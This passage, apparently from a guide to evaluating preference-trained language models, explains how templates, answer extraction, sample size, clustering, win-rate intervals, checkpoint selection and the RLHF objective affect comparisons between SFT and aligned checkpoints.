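| Before | 95.4% | 56.2% | 54% |
| After IPO | 54.8% | 46.0% | 25% |

So IPO lowered the model's score by 10 points or 28 points, depending on the denominator. The 10-point drop is closer to the loss of knowledge, though not an exact measure of it, because the model may keep to the format more easily on some questions than on others. The 28-point drop is closer to what a user would notice. An evaluator should publish the share of unreadable answers for each checkpoint and give both scores if the shares differ. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), for example, reports that 0% of answers were unreadable both before and after training, which rules out unreadable answers as an explanation for its results.

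### The chat template

Yamamoto and Kawahara also had a problem with the chat template. They tested the chat version of Gemma 4 E2B on MMLU by likelihood, without its chat template, and it scored 0.290, where guessing gives 0.25. After further training on plain text, it scored 0.528. Someone who saw only these two scores might conclude that the model had learned a great deal from the extra text.

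A second program gave almost the same low score (0.2894 against 0.2899), so the cause wasn't a software bug. Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute the score to testing a chat model as if it were continuing ordinary text, a skill that the plain-text training then restored. Google reports that the same model scored 60.0% on the harder MMLU-Pro with its template and thinking mode, which also makes it hard to believe that the model knew so little. Yamamoto and Kawahara were right to leave the 0.290 out of their comparison table and measure the effect of preference training from the 0.528 checkpoint.

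Turning the template on can lower the score. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes a test of six models on 200 mathematics questions each, with one worked example in every prompt. The template lowered accuracy for all six models, usually substantially.

Evaluations that use the chat template can still format prompts differently. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) examines how the EleutherAI harness formats MMLU-Pro with Qwen 3's template. The harness added "Let's think step by step" after the question and gave the model no way to reason inside the special markers where it had learned to do so. As a result, the prompt didn't look like anything from the model's training, even with the template on.

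As in the preference comparison, the evaluator should prompt the SFT checkpoint and the aligned model with the template used in their training. Before starting a long run, the evaluator should print one complete prompt, including the markers, and read it. It also helps to repeat one benchmark without the template. If the aligned model scores higher than the SFT checkpoint in one run and lower in the other, the difference is mostly due to the prompt.

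### Examples in the prompt

Evaluators often put a few solved questions, called shots, before the real one. Three papers from 2026 used these numbers:

| Benchmark | *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) | *On-Policy Self-Training* | *IronLLM* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| HellaSwag | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Winogrande | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Any of these choices is fine within one evaluation, but scores from different columns aren't comparable. The examples show the model what an answer should look like, which a base model needs more than a chat model does. Comparing a base model with an aligned model without examples will tend to exaggerate how much training added. With many examples, the aligned model may copy a format it would never use with a real user, so a formatting problem may not show up in the results.

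### Strict and flexible extraction

GSM8K answers are numbers, and the EleutherAI harness has two rules for extracting them from a model's response. The strict rule accepts a number only if it follows the marker used in the prompt's examples. The flexible rule takes the last number in the response.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared training methods on Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.69% under the strict rule and 62.93% under the flexible one. Both rules scored the same outputs, yet the results differ by nearly 700 of the test's 1,319 problems. The table also includes two versions that Li trained from this model.

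| 3B model | Strict | Flexible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before further training | 10.69% | 62.93% |
| After SFT | 18.04% | 44.28% |
| After DPO | 16.45% | 42.91% |

Under the strict rule DPO raised the score by 6 points, and under the flexible rule it lowered the score by 20. What probably happened under the strict rule is that DPO taught the model to use the marker more often. The flexible score is harder to interpret. The model may have become worse at arithmetic, or it may have started writing other numbers after its answer, in which case the rule picks up the wrong one. Only the saved outputs can settle it. (Li's table calls the starting model "Base", but it is Qwen's Instruct version, which had already been through SFT and preference training. It would be wrong to read 10.69% as the score of an untuned model.)

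The flexible rule sometimes gives a lower score than the strict rule. At 7 billion parameters, the version trained with SimPO, another relative of DPO, scored 85.82% under the strict rule and 80.97% under the flexible rule. The DPO version scored lower than SimPO under the strict rule (83.85%) but higher under the flexible rule (84.99%). Li treats the strict scores as the main result, and some of the study's claims about which method is best depend on that choice.

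Applying both rules takes no extra model runs. If their scores agree to within a point or two for each checkpoint, the evaluator can use either. If they don't, the evaluator should mark by hand about fifty answers on which the rules disagree, and correct the rule that turns out to be wrong. The evaluator then has to mark every checkpoint again with the corrected rule.

### Comparing two checkpoints question by question

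Even with identical settings, a small change in score may be due to chance. In the *Index SLM Technical Report*, the knowledge score fell from 2.218 at the SFT checkpoint to 2.123 after DPO, while the instruction-following score rose from 2.143 to 2.178. The report describes knowledge as "essentially unchanged" and instruction following as modestly better, although the fall was almost three times as large as the rise. To judge whether that description is fair, the evaluator needs each checkpoint's result on each question, not just the averages.

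Yamamoto and Kawahara tested a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters before and after preference training, using 8,819 questions about facts that had changed over time. A language model marked the replies against known answers. Accuracy fell from 0.901 to 0.870. They report that 1,001 answers went from right to wrong and 725 from wrong to right. The numbers of answers that stayed right and stayed wrong can be estimated from the two accuracies.

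| | Right after | Wrong after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right before | 6,945 | 1,001 |
| Wrong before | 725 | 148 |

McNemar's test uses only the 1,726 questions on which the outcome changed, because the rest say nothing about which checkpoint is better. If training had made no difference overall, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With b answers lost and c gained, the test computes

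z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (1,001 − 725) / √1,726 = 6.6

Chance alone gives a value beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time and almost never gives one as large as 6.6, so the loss is real, at least for questions like these.

The formula is an approximation that works poorly when few answers change, so exact coin-toss probabilities are better below about 25 changes. For example, if a checkpoint loses eight correct answers and gains three, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided 23% of the time.

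The standard error of the difference shows how large the loss might be. For n questions marked right or wrong, it is

SE = √{ [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n }

The standard error here is 0.47 points. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side) from a 2.2-point loss to a 4.1-point loss.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error of the change that works for any kind of score. The evaluator subtracts each question's "before" score from its "after" score, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by √n, where n is the number of questions. This formula is needed when the evaluator averages several sampled answers to each question. In Miller's example, where questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance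 of a model's score. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because that changes the behaviour being tested and can even make the scores vary more from question to question.

A paired comparison usually has a smaller standard error than one that treats the two scores as unrelated, because both checkpoints tend to miss the same questions. In the Qwen3 example, however, the correlation between correctness before and after preference training was only about 0.04, so pairing reduced the standard error only from 0.48 points to 0.47. Training had changed the outcome on a fifth of the questions, partly because the model gave facts that belonged to other questions. This happened in 71.8% of the answers that went from right to wrong.

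None of these calculations accounts for variation between training runs. Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model with DPO twice, changing only the random seed, and the strict scores were 16.45% and 12.43%. McNemar's test can show that one checkpoint is better than another, but a claim about the training method needs several runs. *Rethinking Local Learning* reports averages over three runs, which is a sensible minimum when compute allows.

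### How many questions it takes

The evaluator can work out in advance whether a benchmark is large enough. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. To reach it, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, writes the required number of shared questions as

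N = 2.80² · σ² / (p_A − p_B)²

where p_A and p_B are the two accuracies and σ² is the variance of the difference on a single question:

σ² = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2ρ · √[ p_A(1 − p_A) · p_B(1 − p_B) ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' right answers. In Kotawala's example, the accuracies are 65% and 60% and ρ is 0.30. The variance is then 0.2275 + 0.24 − 0.14, or about 0.327, and the formula gives 1,028 questions. It would give 1,468 if ρ were 0, and 294 if ρ were 0.8, as it might be after light training.

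Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of questions, which rules out many popular benchmarks for small effects. With the same variance as in the example, these are the smallest differences that benchmarks of various sizes can detect with 80% power:

| Benchmark | Questions | Smallest detectable difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 29 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 12.5 points |
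| IFEval | 541 | 6.9 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.4 points |
| MATH | 5,000 | 2.3 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 1.5 points |

A report that HumanEval was "unchanged" after preference training is therefore compatible with a loss of several points.

Standard power calculators can lead users to plan too few questions for a paired comparison. To detect a difference between 65% and 60%, G*Power and R's pwr package both give 736 questions per group, assuming the groups are separate. Multiplying 736 by 1 − ρ to allow for pairing gives 515, which is half the correct number. The 736 already assumes a second group of the same size, and its formula contains the variance of only one group, whereas the paired calculation needs the variance of the difference. Kotawala describes this as a user error that the tools make easy.

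Kotawala also applied the formula to results from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The data covered five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, Winogrande and GSM8K, for 40 comparisons. Pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Even so, in 11 of the 40 comparisons, the benchmark had too few questions to detect a difference of the observed size with 80% power.

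| Gap in accuracy | Comparisons | Unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

Two models in an unresolved comparison may still differ in quality, and the difference between their scores can even be statistically significant. On HellaSwag's 10,042 questions, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B scored 0.46 points apart. The approximate version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 5% threshold, and the exact version gave 0.054. HellaSwag has only about half the questions needed to detect a gap that small reliably.

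Using many benchmarks also produces false alarms. When nothing has changed, eight independent tests at the 5% level have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one. After Kotawala corrected for the 40 comparisons, the number of unresolved comparisons rose from 11 to 14. The simplest protection is to name one or two main benchmarks beforehand and treat the others as supporting evidence.

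### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far treat every question as independent evidence, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. DROP has more than 9,000 questions about fewer than 600 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less evidence than ten questions about ten passages.

Clustered standard errors correct for this. For a before-and-after comparison, the evaluator takes the difference on each question, subtracts the average difference, and adds up what remains within each group. The standard error is then

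SE = (1/n) · √( sum over groups of [group total]² )

If the differences within a group tend to have the same sign, their totals are large and so is the standard error. If the differences are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the standard error is close to the ordinary one.

Miller found that clustering made the standard error of Anthropic models' scores 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test; 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages; and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. DROP's questions therefore carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

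These ratios apply to a single model's score. Kotawala compared the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, treating its 14 subjects as groups. Of the nine comparisons between neighbours in the ranking, four were unresolved without the correction and six with it. The fourth- and fifth-placed models were 6.6 points apart, which would ordinarily take 432 questions to detect. But the gap came mainly from a few subjects, so accounting for clustering raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains.

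Fourteen groups are too few for a precise estimate, and the count of unresolved comparisons ranged from five to nine when Kotawala grouped the questions in other ways. Still, preference training could easily have the same kind of uneven effect, such as lowering accuracy in law but not in physics. The evaluator should therefore list the change for each subject beside the overall figure. If one subject accounts for most of the change, the average depends heavily on how many questions the benchmark has on that subject.

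## What a win rate on fifty prompts can and cannot show

Preference comparisons tend to be much smaller than capability benchmarks. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, while MT-Bench has 80 questions and the earlier comparison between the SFT and SFT+DPO models used 50 prompts. With so few prompts, chance can easily hide a real improvement or create an apparent one.

If an aligned model beats its SFT checkpoint on 30 of 50 prompts, with no ties, its 60% win rate is not clear evidence of improvement. If the two models were equally good, each verdict would be like a fair coin toss, and 50 tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 20 about 20% of the time.

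### Thirty wins out of fifty

A confidence interval shows which true win rates are compatible with the result. The true win rate θ is the one the evaluator would get from an unlimited supply of similar prompts. The Wilson interval, a method from 1927, includes every θ that satisfies

|p̂ − θ| ≤ z · √[ θ(1 − θ)/n ]

where p̂ is the observed win rate, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in θ, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

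[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

If the aligned model wins 30 of 50 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 46% to 72%. The model might be slightly worse than the SFT checkpoint, or it might win almost three comparisons out of four. The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the judge wrongly favours one model, more prompts won't correct that.

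To test for significance, the evaluator can add up the coin-toss probabilities of every split at least as lopsided as the observed one. The total is 6.5% for 32 wins and 3.3% for 33, so a model needs 33 wins out of 50, an observed win rate of 66%, to pass the usual 5% threshold. (With 32 wins the Wilson interval starts at 50.1%, so it just excludes 50% although the exact test isn't significant. The evaluator should decide beforehand which method counts.)

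On fifty prompts, a model with a true win rate of 60% gets 33 or more wins only about 24% of the time, so the test will usually fail to confirm an improvement of that size.

The significant results also overstate a true win rate of 60%, since all of them have an observed win rate of at least 66%. They average about 69%. If developers publish their 50-prompt comparisons only when the result is significant, readers will see gains roughly twice as large as the real ones.

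### Normal, Wilson and Bayesian intervals

Many evaluators use a simpler formula for the interval, p̂ ± 1.96 · √[ p̂(1 − p̂)/n ]. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. For 30 wins in 50, it gives 46% to 74%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to test how well such intervals work on small samples. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 sets. They repeated this with five random seeds. Because they knew the true rates, they could count how often each kind of interval contained them.

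With 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by resampling the observed results thousands of times, also fell short of 95%. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even on the smaller samples.

The 92.5% is an average over all possible success rates, and the problem is much worse at some rates than at others. With 50 prompts and a true win rate of 50%, exact calculation shows that normal and Wilson intervals both contain the true rate 93.5% of the time. At a true win rate of 10%, the normal interval contains it 88% of the time and the Wilson interval 97%. So the choice of interval hardly matters when an aligned model faces its own SFT checkpoint, but it matters when a small model faces a much stronger opponent.

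The normal formula fails if a model wins no comparisons, because it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals like this in real results from a 20-question test of tool use. For no wins in 50, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7%.

The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which win rates are plausible before anyone sees the results. If all win rates are equally plausible, the distribution after the results is

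Beta(1 + wins, 1 + losses)

and its middle 95% is the interval. For 30 wins and 20 losses this again runs from 46% to 72%. SciPy, a free Python library, computes both the Wilson and the Bayesian interval in a line or two, which is one reason why Bowyer and colleagues see no need to name a sample size at which the normal formula becomes safe.

The same distribution gives a 92% probability that the aligned model is better than its SFT checkpoint. This sounds far more encouraging than a non-significant test, but it depends on a flat prior, which treats true win rates of 50% and 95% as equally plausible. That is hard to believe of two closely related checkpoints. With a prior centred on 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points, the probability falls to 79%. Bowyer and colleagues chose the flat prior so that the results alone would determine the interval. That is reasonable for an interval, but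 an evaluator who quotes the probability should give it under both priors.

### How many prompts it takes

As with benchmarks, 80% power requires a true difference of 2.80 standard errors. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 0.5/√n, so if d is the distance of the true win rate from 50%, written as a fraction, then

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n

and solving for n gives

n = 2.80² / 4d² = 1.96/d²

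Detecting a true win rate of 60% (d = 0.10) takes about 196 prompts. At 55%, d is half as large, so it takes four times as many prompts, about 785.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the same formula with 90% power, which changes the 0.84 to 1.28 and the rule to n = 2.63/d². The table shows both versions and the exact probability that a 50-prompt test gives a significant result in the better model's favour.

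| True win rate | Power with 50 prompts | Prompts for 80% power | Prompts for 90% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 8% | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 24% | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 51% | 87 | 117 |
| 70% | 78% | 49 | 66 |
| 80% | 99% | 22 | 29 |

The formula also gives the smallest true win rate that n prompts can detect with 80% power, which is 50% plus 140/√n points. If an evaluator compares two checkpoints directly on the prompts of a public benchmark, this minimum is about 66% for MT-Bench's 80 questions, 56% for Arena-Hard's original 500 prompts, and 55% for AlpacaEval's 805.

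These numbers hold only if every prompt produces a winner. Lee discards ties, so the rule gives the number of decisive verdicts needed. To get the number of prompts, the evaluator has to divide that by the share of prompts that produce a winner. In the comparison between the SFT and SFT+DPO models, only 11 of the 50 prompts did. At that rate, getting 196 decisive verdicts would take about 890 prompts.

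The six wins and five losses in that comparison say almost nothing about which model wins when the judge sees a difference, as the Wilson interval runs from 28% to 79%. If each tie counts as half a win, however, the result is more informative. With w the share of wins and l the share of losses, the standard error is then

SE = √{ [ (w + l) − (w − l)² ] / 4n }

The win rate is 51% with a standard error of 3.3 points, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 44% to 58%. DPO may have helped or hurt a little, but it probably didn't make a large difference on prompts like these. The ties suggest that the two models were often about equally good, or equally bad.

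### Planning from a pilot

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments to estimate d, the win rate's distance from 50%, and then calculating the full sample size as 2.63/d². In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 judgments, so the full sample is 2.63/0.06², or about 731 judgments. Lee concludes that if a study with a typical budget of 500 or fewer judgments finds no significant difference, the evaluator should attribute the result to the budget and not infer that the models are equal.

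The conclusion is right, but the 731 is much less certain than it looks. The Wilson interval for 28 wins out of 50 is 42% to 69%. If the true win rate were 69%, about 74 judgments would be enough, but if it were 51%, it would take over 26,000. The true rate could also be below 50%, in which case there would be no improvement for a larger study to detect.

Lee does have evidence that early results are informative. Across pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, the margin after 50 judgments had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the final margin. But some of those pairs were very unequal, and the fact that 50 judgments are enough to distinguish a pair with an 80% win rate from one with a 55% win rate doesn't mean they are enough to distinguish 53% from 58%.

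It is better to plan from the smallest improvement that would affect the decision. If a developer would release the aligned model only if it won at least 55% of comparisons, the study needs about 785 prompts, whatever the pilot's win rate. The pilot is still useful for estimating the share of ties and finding faults in the set-up.

Lee also suggests reducing the number of judgments needed by switching to a curated benchmark such as MT-Bench, arguing that curated prompts produce larger margins. Lee's own figures don't clearly support this. The median pair of models was 28.5 points from an even split on MT-Bench and 32.1 on Chatbot Arena, and 20% of pairs were within 10 points of an even split on MT-Bench, compared with 18% on Chatbot Arena. The two sets contain different pairs, and MT-Bench has only 15, so these figures don't show the opposite either.

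For pairs that appear in both, Lee reports about 1.5 times as much variation between prompts on the Arena. But Arena users rarely repeat a prompt, so most prompts have a single vote, and the variation between prompts includes the randomness of individual votes. An evaluator therefore shouldn't count on curated prompts to reduce the sample size needed. Even if they did, the win rate would apply to the curated prompts, not to the model's intended use.

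Judging some kinds of prompt more often than others doesn't help much either. Lee proves that when a model's advantage is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, no such scheme does substantially better than sampling each kind in proportion to its share. First finding the most revealing kinds and then concentrating on them can help when only a few kinds of prompt separate the models, but Lee found little sign of this in the Arena data.

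### More prompts or more answers

An evaluator with only 50 suitable prompts can collect more verdicts by having both models answer each prompt several times. This helps, but less than one would expect from the number of verdicts.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of chance variation. Data noise comes from the choice of prompts, since another 50 prompts might suit the tested model better or worse. Prediction noise comes from sampling, since the same model can write a good answer to a prompt on one attempt and a bad one on the next. For a win rate, let s(x) be the probability that the tested model wins on prompt x when both models write new answers. Without ties,

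W(1 − W) = V_prompt + V_answer

where W is the overall win rate, V_prompt is the variance of s(x) across prompts, and V_answer is the average of s(x)(1 − s(x)). With n prompts and K pairs of answers to each, the standard error is

SE = √[ (V_prompt + V_answer/K) / n ]

Increasing K shrinks only the second term. Suppose W is 50%, V_prompt is 0.10 and V_answer is 0.15, values chosen only for illustration.

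| Prompts | Pairs of answers per prompt | Verdicts | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 50 | 8 | 400 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.7 points |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 3.0 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |

Answering 50 prompts eight times each takes as many verdicts as answering 400 prompts once, but the standard error is nearly twice as large. The 400 verdicts on 50 prompts give about the same precision as one verdict on each of 105 prompts. Even with unlimited answers to each of the 50 prompts, the standard error would still be 4.5 points. If an evaluator treated the 400 verdicts as independent in the Wilson formula, the interval would be about half as wide as it should be.

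For a fixed number of verdicts, it's always at least as good to use more prompts. Repeated answers make sense when prompts are expensive, for example because a specialist has to write them. The most efficient number of answers per prompt is then

K = √[ (V_answer / V_prompt) · (cost of a prompt / cost of a verdict) ]

where the cost of a verdict includes generating the two answers. With the same variances and a prompt that costs ten times as much as a verdict, K is √15, or about four.

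The evaluator can estimate V_answer from a small trial in which both models answer each prompt twice. The two verdicts on a prompt disagree with probability 2s(x)(1 − s(x)), so V_answer is half the disagreement rate across prompts. A rate of 30% corresponds to the 0.15 used here.

Wang measured both kinds of noise for very many pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half that from sampling the models' answers. On HumanEval, Wang estimates that two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the evaluator treats their scores as unrelated. Comparing them question by question lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each question lowers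 it further, to between 2 and 4.

If win rates behaved the same way, repeated answers would help more than the table shows. With variances of 0.05 and 0.20, for example, eight answers to each of 50 prompts would give a standard error of 3.9 points instead of 4.9. But all of Wang's data come from questions with right and wrong answers, and Wang says the findings still need testing on other kinds of evaluation, so running the small trial is safer than assuming the same ratio.

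Miller's warning against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores also applies here. In Wang's results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but their total was about the same.

Data noise disappears only if the evaluator cares about no prompts other than those tested. If a housing office's assistant will only ever receive the same 50 questions, eight answers to each give a standard error of 1.9 points. But most evaluators want to know how the model will do on prompts they haven't seen.

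A language-model judge can also add noise, because it may score the same answer differently a second time, as Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) point out in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*. Repeating the judgment reduces this noise but, like repeating the answers, doesn't add any prompts.

### How chance makes the two tests disagree

Suppose preference training has raised a model's true win rate against the SFT checkpoint to 60%, which a 50-prompt test detects 24% of the time, and has raised its accuracy by an amount that the benchmark detects 80% of the time. The two tests use different questions, so their sampling errors are independent, and the chance that both detect an improvement is 0.24 × 0.80, or about 19%.

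| Win rate | Benchmark | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significant gain | Significant gain | 19% |
| Not significant | Significant gain | 61% |
| Significant gain | Not significant | 5% |
| Not significant | Not significant | 15% |

The preference test and the capability test disagree 66% of the time. In most of those cases, the evaluator would see that the model has become more capable but the judge doesn't prefer it, and might look for an explanation such as a dull writing style or a biased judge. The only cause is that the preference test has too few prompts. Using about 200 prompts would give both tests 80% power and cut the disagreements to 32%. With 90% power in both, they would still disagree 18% of the time.

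A model with a true win rate of 55% will lose more comparisons than it wins in about 20% of 50-prompt tests. If its accuracy has also gone up, an evaluator who runs one of those tests will see higher accuracy but a win rate below 50%, even though the model has improved on both measures.

Comparing the two intervals is more informative than comparing the two labels. A benchmark gain of 5 points (interval 2 to 8) does not conflict with a win rate of 56% (interval 42% to 69%), because the win rate is compatible with a large improvement, no change, or a moderate loss.

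An even split on fifty prompts doesn't show that two models are equally good, because the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 37% to 63%. With an even split on 400 prompts, the interval would run from 45% to 55%.

### Topics and rare failures

Fifty prompts spread evenly over five topics also give little information about any one topic, because each has only ten. Six wins out of ten give an interval from 31% to 83%, and the model needs nine wins for significance. If the model in the earlier example won 70% of ten writing prompts and 40% of ten maths prompts, the interval for the 30-point gap would run from −12 to 72 points.

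Bowyer and colleagues recommend treating each subtask of a large benchmark as a separate small sample, because questions from different subtasks aren't interchangeable. An evaluator who wants to make separate claims about writing and maths has to use the same formula to plan the number of prompts for each. Searching many topics for one that stands out will also produce false alarms, as searching many benchmarks does.

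Fifty prompts are even less useful for finding rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous or nonsensical answer to one prompt in 100, a 50-prompt test will contain no such answer about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61). A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 299 prompts. Even when such a failure occurs, a win rate can hide it, because a terrible answer counts as one loss, just like an answer slightly worse than the opponent's. Reading the losing answers is a quick way to notice the difference. To measure how often a failure happens, the evaluator needs prompts that are likely to provoke it.

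### Reused prompts and the best of ten checkpoints

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator tests one model once. In practice, developers often save several checkpoints during training, test all of them and report the best.

If ten checkpoints are all exactly as good as the opponent, and the evaluator tests each on its own 50 prompts, each observed win rate has a standard error of 7.1 points. The highest of ten values from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the highest observed win rate will average about 61%. The chance that at least one checkpoint reaches the 33 wins needed for significance is about 15%. With 400 prompts for each checkpoint, the highest win rate would average about 54%.

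Real checkpoints do differ somewhat, but with only fifty prompts those differences don't help much. Say the checkpoints' true win rates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest observed win rate will then be about 11 points above the average, while that checkpoint's true win rate is less than 1 point above the average. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score does no harm, since it's at least slightly more likely to be good than the others, but it's a mistake to report the score used to choose it.

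The solution is to test the chosen checkpoint once on new prompts. If all ten checkpoints were equally good, that second result would average the correct 50%. An evaluator with 300 prompts could use 100 to choose the checkpoint and the other 200 for the final test.

Developers can also overuse a set of prompts by tuning one setting at a time. They change the learning rate, test on the same 50 prompts, keep the change if the win rate rises, then do the same with β or the training data. Each decision fits the model a little more closely to those particular prompts. After twenty rounds, the prompts have become a development set even though the model never trained on them, and the win rate on them is no longer a fair estimate of the win rate on new prompts.

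Adding prompts until the result becomes significant makes a false positive more likely. If an evaluator judges five batches of 100 prompts, tests the accumulated results at the 5% level after each batch and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. Evaluators should fix the number of prompts in advance unless they use a method designed for repeated testing.

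The Stanford course project mentioned earlier had sensible safeguards against this. Its rules, *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, encouraged students to refine their methods heavily and check them on a public validation set. The instructors used a hidden set of prompts for the leaderboard and limited the number of submissions, so overusing the public prompts would not have helped a team much on the hidden ones.

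A hidden test can still be too small for the comparisons people make with it. Two teams in the course reported leaderboard scores of 0.1125 and 0.1150 for their small Qwen models. These scores are consistent with 45 and 46 wins on a test of 400 prompts, so the second team would rank higher because of a single prompt. The Wilson intervals are almost identical, at 8.5% to 14.7% and 8.7% to 15.0%.

If the true win rates were 11.25% and 11.50%, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 250,000 prompts per model, assuming the two sets of results are independent. Comparing the models question by question would take fewer, but still far more than 400. Reporting the scores as "45 of 400" and "46 of 400" would make it obvious that the gap isn't meaningful, which is harder to see when they are given to four decimal places.

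By contrast, one of those teams had reported a score of 61% earlier in the course. Chance can't explain a fall from 61% to 11% on any reasonable number of prompts. The instructors' original target was 60%, yet the team described its final score as above target too, so the test had probably become harder, for example through a stronger opponent.

### When fifty prompts are enough

Fifty prompts are enough to detect a large difference between two models. Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena that each had at least 200 decisive votes. In the median pair, the better model won about 82% of the votes, a difference that takes 26 judgments to detect with 90% power. Lee notes that this median probably reflects which pairs attracted many votes, because pairs with a clear winner tended to keep collecting votes. Six pairs were within 10 points of an even split, and the median pair among those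 six would need 506 judgments.

Comparing a base model with its SFT checkpoint is likely to be an easy case, because a base model often fails to answer the question at all. In the 50-prompt study described earlier, the SFT model beat the baseline on 32 prompts and lost on one. Coin tosses would produce a split this uneven less than once in 100 million attempts, so the study had ample evidence that the SFT model was better.

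An aligned model and its SFT checkpoint are usually much closer in quality. The Stanford team's DPO model won 62% of comparisons with its SFT checkpoint, which is a fairly large gain for such a test, but detecting a true win rate of 62% still takes about 136 prompts. A few hundred prompts are a reasonable minimum for a typical comparison of this kind, and detecting a gain of 5 points over an even split takes about 800.

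Fifty prompts are also enough to detect a serious fault. If a wrong chat template or a bad training run has cut the aligned model's true win rate to 25%, a 50-prompt test will give a significant result 94% of the time. It therefore makes sense to run 50 prompts first, fix whatever is broken, and use different prompts for the full comparison.

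## When preference training changes the model's capabilities

If an evaluator has ruled out chance and scoring artefacts, training may have changed what the model can do. Preference training can raise the win rate while accuracy stays flat or falls, because its objective contains no term for accuracy.

### What the objective rewards

Written out in full, the RLHF objective is the average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the SFT checkpoint:

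J(π) = E over x ~ D, y ~ π(·|x) of [ r(x, y) ] − β · E over x ~ D of [ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_SFT(·|x) ) ]

Here D is the set of training prompts, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)] over the answers that π writes.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, write its best solution as

π*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

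where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ideal training therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on its reward. DPO aims at the same solution.

To see what this does to accuracy, take a question with a known answer and sort the possible answers into right and wrong. Let a be the SFT checkpoint's probability of answering correctly and a* the aligned model's. Adding up the probabilities in each group gives

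a*/(1 − a*) = a/(1 − a) · M_right/M_wrong

where M_right is the average of exp(r/β) over the SFT checkpoint's right answers and M_wrong is the same average over its wrong ones. Accuracy improves only if M_right is larger, which broadly means that right answers have to earn higher rewards. If the reward has nothing to do with correctness, the ratio is 1 and accuracy stays where it was, however much the win rate rises.

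Suppose an SFT checkpoint answers each question correctly 60% of the time and ends 20% of its answers with a summary. The reward is 1 for an answer with a summary and 0 for one without, and β is 0.5. Training then raises the share of answers with a summary from 20% to 65%. If the judge's preferences match the reward model's, the aligned model wins about 60% of comparisons with the SFT checkpoint. The effect on accuracy depends on which of the SFT checkpoint's answers had summaries.

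| Right answers with a summary, before | Wrong answers with a summary, before | Accuracy after | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% | 43% | 60% |

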